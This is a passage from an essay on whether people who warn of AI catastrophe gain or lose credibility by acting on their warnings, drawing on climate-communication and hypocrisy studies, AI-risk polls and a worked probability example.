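People who warn of AI catastrophe can lose credibility whether or not they act on their warnings. Critics accuse those who live normally of not believing what they say, but the same critics may call them cranks if they sell the house, take the children out of school and move to a remote cabin, and other people will agree.

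A worried person can therefore defend living an ordinary life as a deliberate choice. A legislator will probably hear out a woman with a job, a mortgage and a pension, but he might stop listening if she told him she had given up all three because the end was near. Mowshowitz similarly said that having children makes other people take a worried person more seriously.

Climate scientists who act on their warnings can gain credibility and also be mocked for it. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Study* reported Attari's 2016 results under a headline saying that Americans take scientists more seriously when they "act like eco-nut jobs". British politicians face the same difficulty, according to Faunalytics' *U.K. Politicians Hesitate To Show Off Low-Carbon Behaviors*. Taking the train or eating less meat could show voters that they are committed to climate policy, but voters may also feel judged,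 a reaction psychologists call do-gooder derogation.

The closest test of the double bind is Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*. They recruited 2,362 people online, dropped those whose answers suggested that they were not in the United States, and analysed 2,204. Participants read about Katherine Branner, who recommended a renewable energy package that cost about 10% more than the standard one. Half of them read that she was a leading scientist giving a talk, and half that she was a neighbour. She also described how she lived, in one of three ways:

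- wastefully, in a home among the least efficient 5%, eating a lot of meat and making no effort to fly less;
- fairly sustainably, with the renewable package, less meat than before and fewer flights when possible;
- strictly, with one of the most efficient 1% of homes, no meat or cheese and no flights at all.

| How she lives | Credibility as a scientist (−1 to 1) | Credibility as a neighbour (−1 to 1) | Interest in the package, scientist (1 to 5) | Interest in the package, neighbour (1 to 5) |
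|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wastefully | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.57 | 2.87 |
| Fairly sustainably | 0.56 | 0.59 | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| Strictly | 0.57 | 0.56 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

The wasteful scientist lost much more credibility than the wasteful neighbour, perhaps because people hold experts to a higher standard. Most prominent warnings about AI come from experts, so the scientist is the more relevant comparison.

Strict living did not make Branner more credible, but it did not make her less credible either, which counts against the idea that unusual conduct ruins a speaker's reputation. She was 0.1 points less persuasive overall than when she lived fairly sustainably, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). For the scientist, wasteful living lowered interest by 0.51 points and strict living lowered it by 0.11.

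These results support only part of the argument for a conventional life. They suggest that someone who warns of a danger gains credibility by doing a reasonable amount about it, but gains no more by reorganising her whole life. They do not support the claim that doing nothing visible protects her credibility. A woman with an ordinary job and pension who also gives money to safety research and writes to her representatives is probably closest to the fairly sustainable Branner.

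But millions of people give up cheese or flights, and Sparkman and Attari did not test anything as strange as refusing to save for old age in the belief that humanity will be gone by then. They also studied a cause that most of their participants already accepted. A listener who thinks extinction by AI is a silly idea might take drastic conduct as further proof that the speaker is unbalanced, so looking like a crank may hurt a speaker's credibility more on AI than on climate change.

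### Admitting it

Bloom, who asked the professor about his pension, also investigated why people dislike hypocrites, working with Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers and David Rand. Rand also took part in the solar panel research. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) reports five studies, one of which had 619 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*.

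Jordan and colleagues found that when someone condemns a behaviour, people assume that he doesn't behave that way himself. Condemning the behaviour convinced people of this even more than directly claiming to behave well. People judged hypocrites more harshly than those who directly lied about their own conduct. They did not think badly of "honest hypocrites", who condemned something and admitted to doing it. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not improve people's opinion of a hypocrite. Jordan told ZME Science (2017) that people judged honest hypocrites no worse than those who did the same thing and never criticised anybody.

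This suggests that Bloom's professor would have done better to answer the question. He could have said that he still paid into a pension out of habit and found it hard to live as though his forecast were true. Bloom might have thought him inconsistent, but would have had less reason to suspect him of hiding something. Carlsmith's long public account of his doubts about joining Anthropic is this kind of admission.

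Admitting inconsistency may protect a speaker's reputation without making him persuasive. Jordan and her colleagues measured what people thought of a hypocrite, whereas the solar experiments measured whether people took an advocate's advice, which depended on whether they thought he believed it. A professor who admits that he saves at the normal rate is being honest, but he also gives his listeners a reason to think he doesn't quite believe his 99% estimate.

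Some admissions may even hurt the speaker. Huppert and colleagues studied people who admit that a moral question is complicated instead of taking a strict line that they would not always follow. According to a summary published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, hypocrisy hurt the speaker's reputation, but admitting to moral nuance hurt it more. An AI company employee who says that building powerful AI is dangerous, but acceptable for some people in some jobs, is taking a nuanced position like this. He might be more popular if he condemned the whole industry and did not mention his salary.

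### Warnings about AI

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies how a person warning of AI catastrophe behaves and measures how much people believe the warning. Any conclusion about AI from the research on solar panels and climate scientists is therefore an inference. Researchers could easily design a direct test by showing several groups the same warning and telling each group it came from a different person, such as a current employee, someone who resigned and lost her shares, a professor with a pension, or a professor without one.

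Existing studies tested other questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard discussion of Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Afterwards, the median attendee put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 70% if AI development continues unimpeded. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it.

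Soares spoke at the event and helped write the paper, the audience had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group. He also lives more consistently with his warning than most warners do, but the survey cannot show whether the audience knew or cared about that, and they may have responded only to his arguments.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper attributes this partly to people's reluctance to think about death. If so, a speaker who acts on her warnings of extinction may gain less from doing so than an advocate of solar panels gains from installing them, because listeners who don't want to think about extinction will not spend long wondering whether she believes in it.

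Polls taken after Coxon's resignation found that the public was worried about AI. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026. In that poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, and 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival.

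The best before-and-after figure shows little change in public opinion around the time of the resignation. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society was 36% in August and 39% in September, and with samples of this size the rise could be chance. The question was also about AI's present effects, not extinction, and other events in September, including Amodei's essay, could have affected the answers.

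Companies find it particularly hard to show through sacrifice that they believe their own warnings, because a sacrifice can also be good publicity. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, saying it was too powerful for general release. Anthropic presumably gave up sales. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* reports that Altman called the decision "fear-based marketing". Soon afterwards OpenAI released its own security tool, also with restricted access. Each company may have been sincerely cautious, but a company that didn't believe in the danger might also restrict a product to make it sound impressive, so the restriction is weak evidence that the company believes its warning.

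### Conviction and truth

The experiments show what persuades people, but not whether it should. A man who eats a death cap in good faith proves that he thinks it is safe, but it is still poisonous, even though he will look well for several hours. In 1844 thousands of Americans followed the preacher William Miller in expecting Christ to return on 22 October. Some left their crops in the fields or closed their businesses, and nobody could reasonably have doubted their sincerity, but their prediction was wrong.

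A listener who relies on an expert's word should still give some weight to a sacrifice, because it is evidence that the expert is sincere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% herself, but would put it at 10% if she were sure that a particular researcher believed in it. She is 80% confident that he does, so her estimate should be about 9%. The researcher then gives up a fortune to act on his warning. If sincere people are 20 times as likely to do this as insincere ones, as in the earlier example, she becomes 99% confident in his sincerity, and her estimate rises to about 10%. If she had started out only 20% confident, the same sacrifice would have raised her estimate from 6% to about 9%. The sacrifice has more effect on people who suspected that he was lying, but it cannot raise her estimate above 10%, the figure she would give if she were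 sure he was sincere.

Homeowners in Connecticut had better reason to follow their ambassadors than an audience has to believe a researcher outside the AI companies because he stopped paying into a pension. An ambassador who bought panels had looked at the price and the likely savings and spent his own money, so his choice gave his neighbours some evidence about whether the panels were worth buying. The researcher's decision about his pension does not test his forecast.

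Audiences who believe only warners who visibly change their lives will get a distorted picture of expert opinion. Only people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, such as Soares, have reason to change their saving drastically. These audiences will therefore mostly believe the warners with the highest estimates of the risk and dismiss the others as insincere, although the others' ordinary lives fit their estimates quite well.
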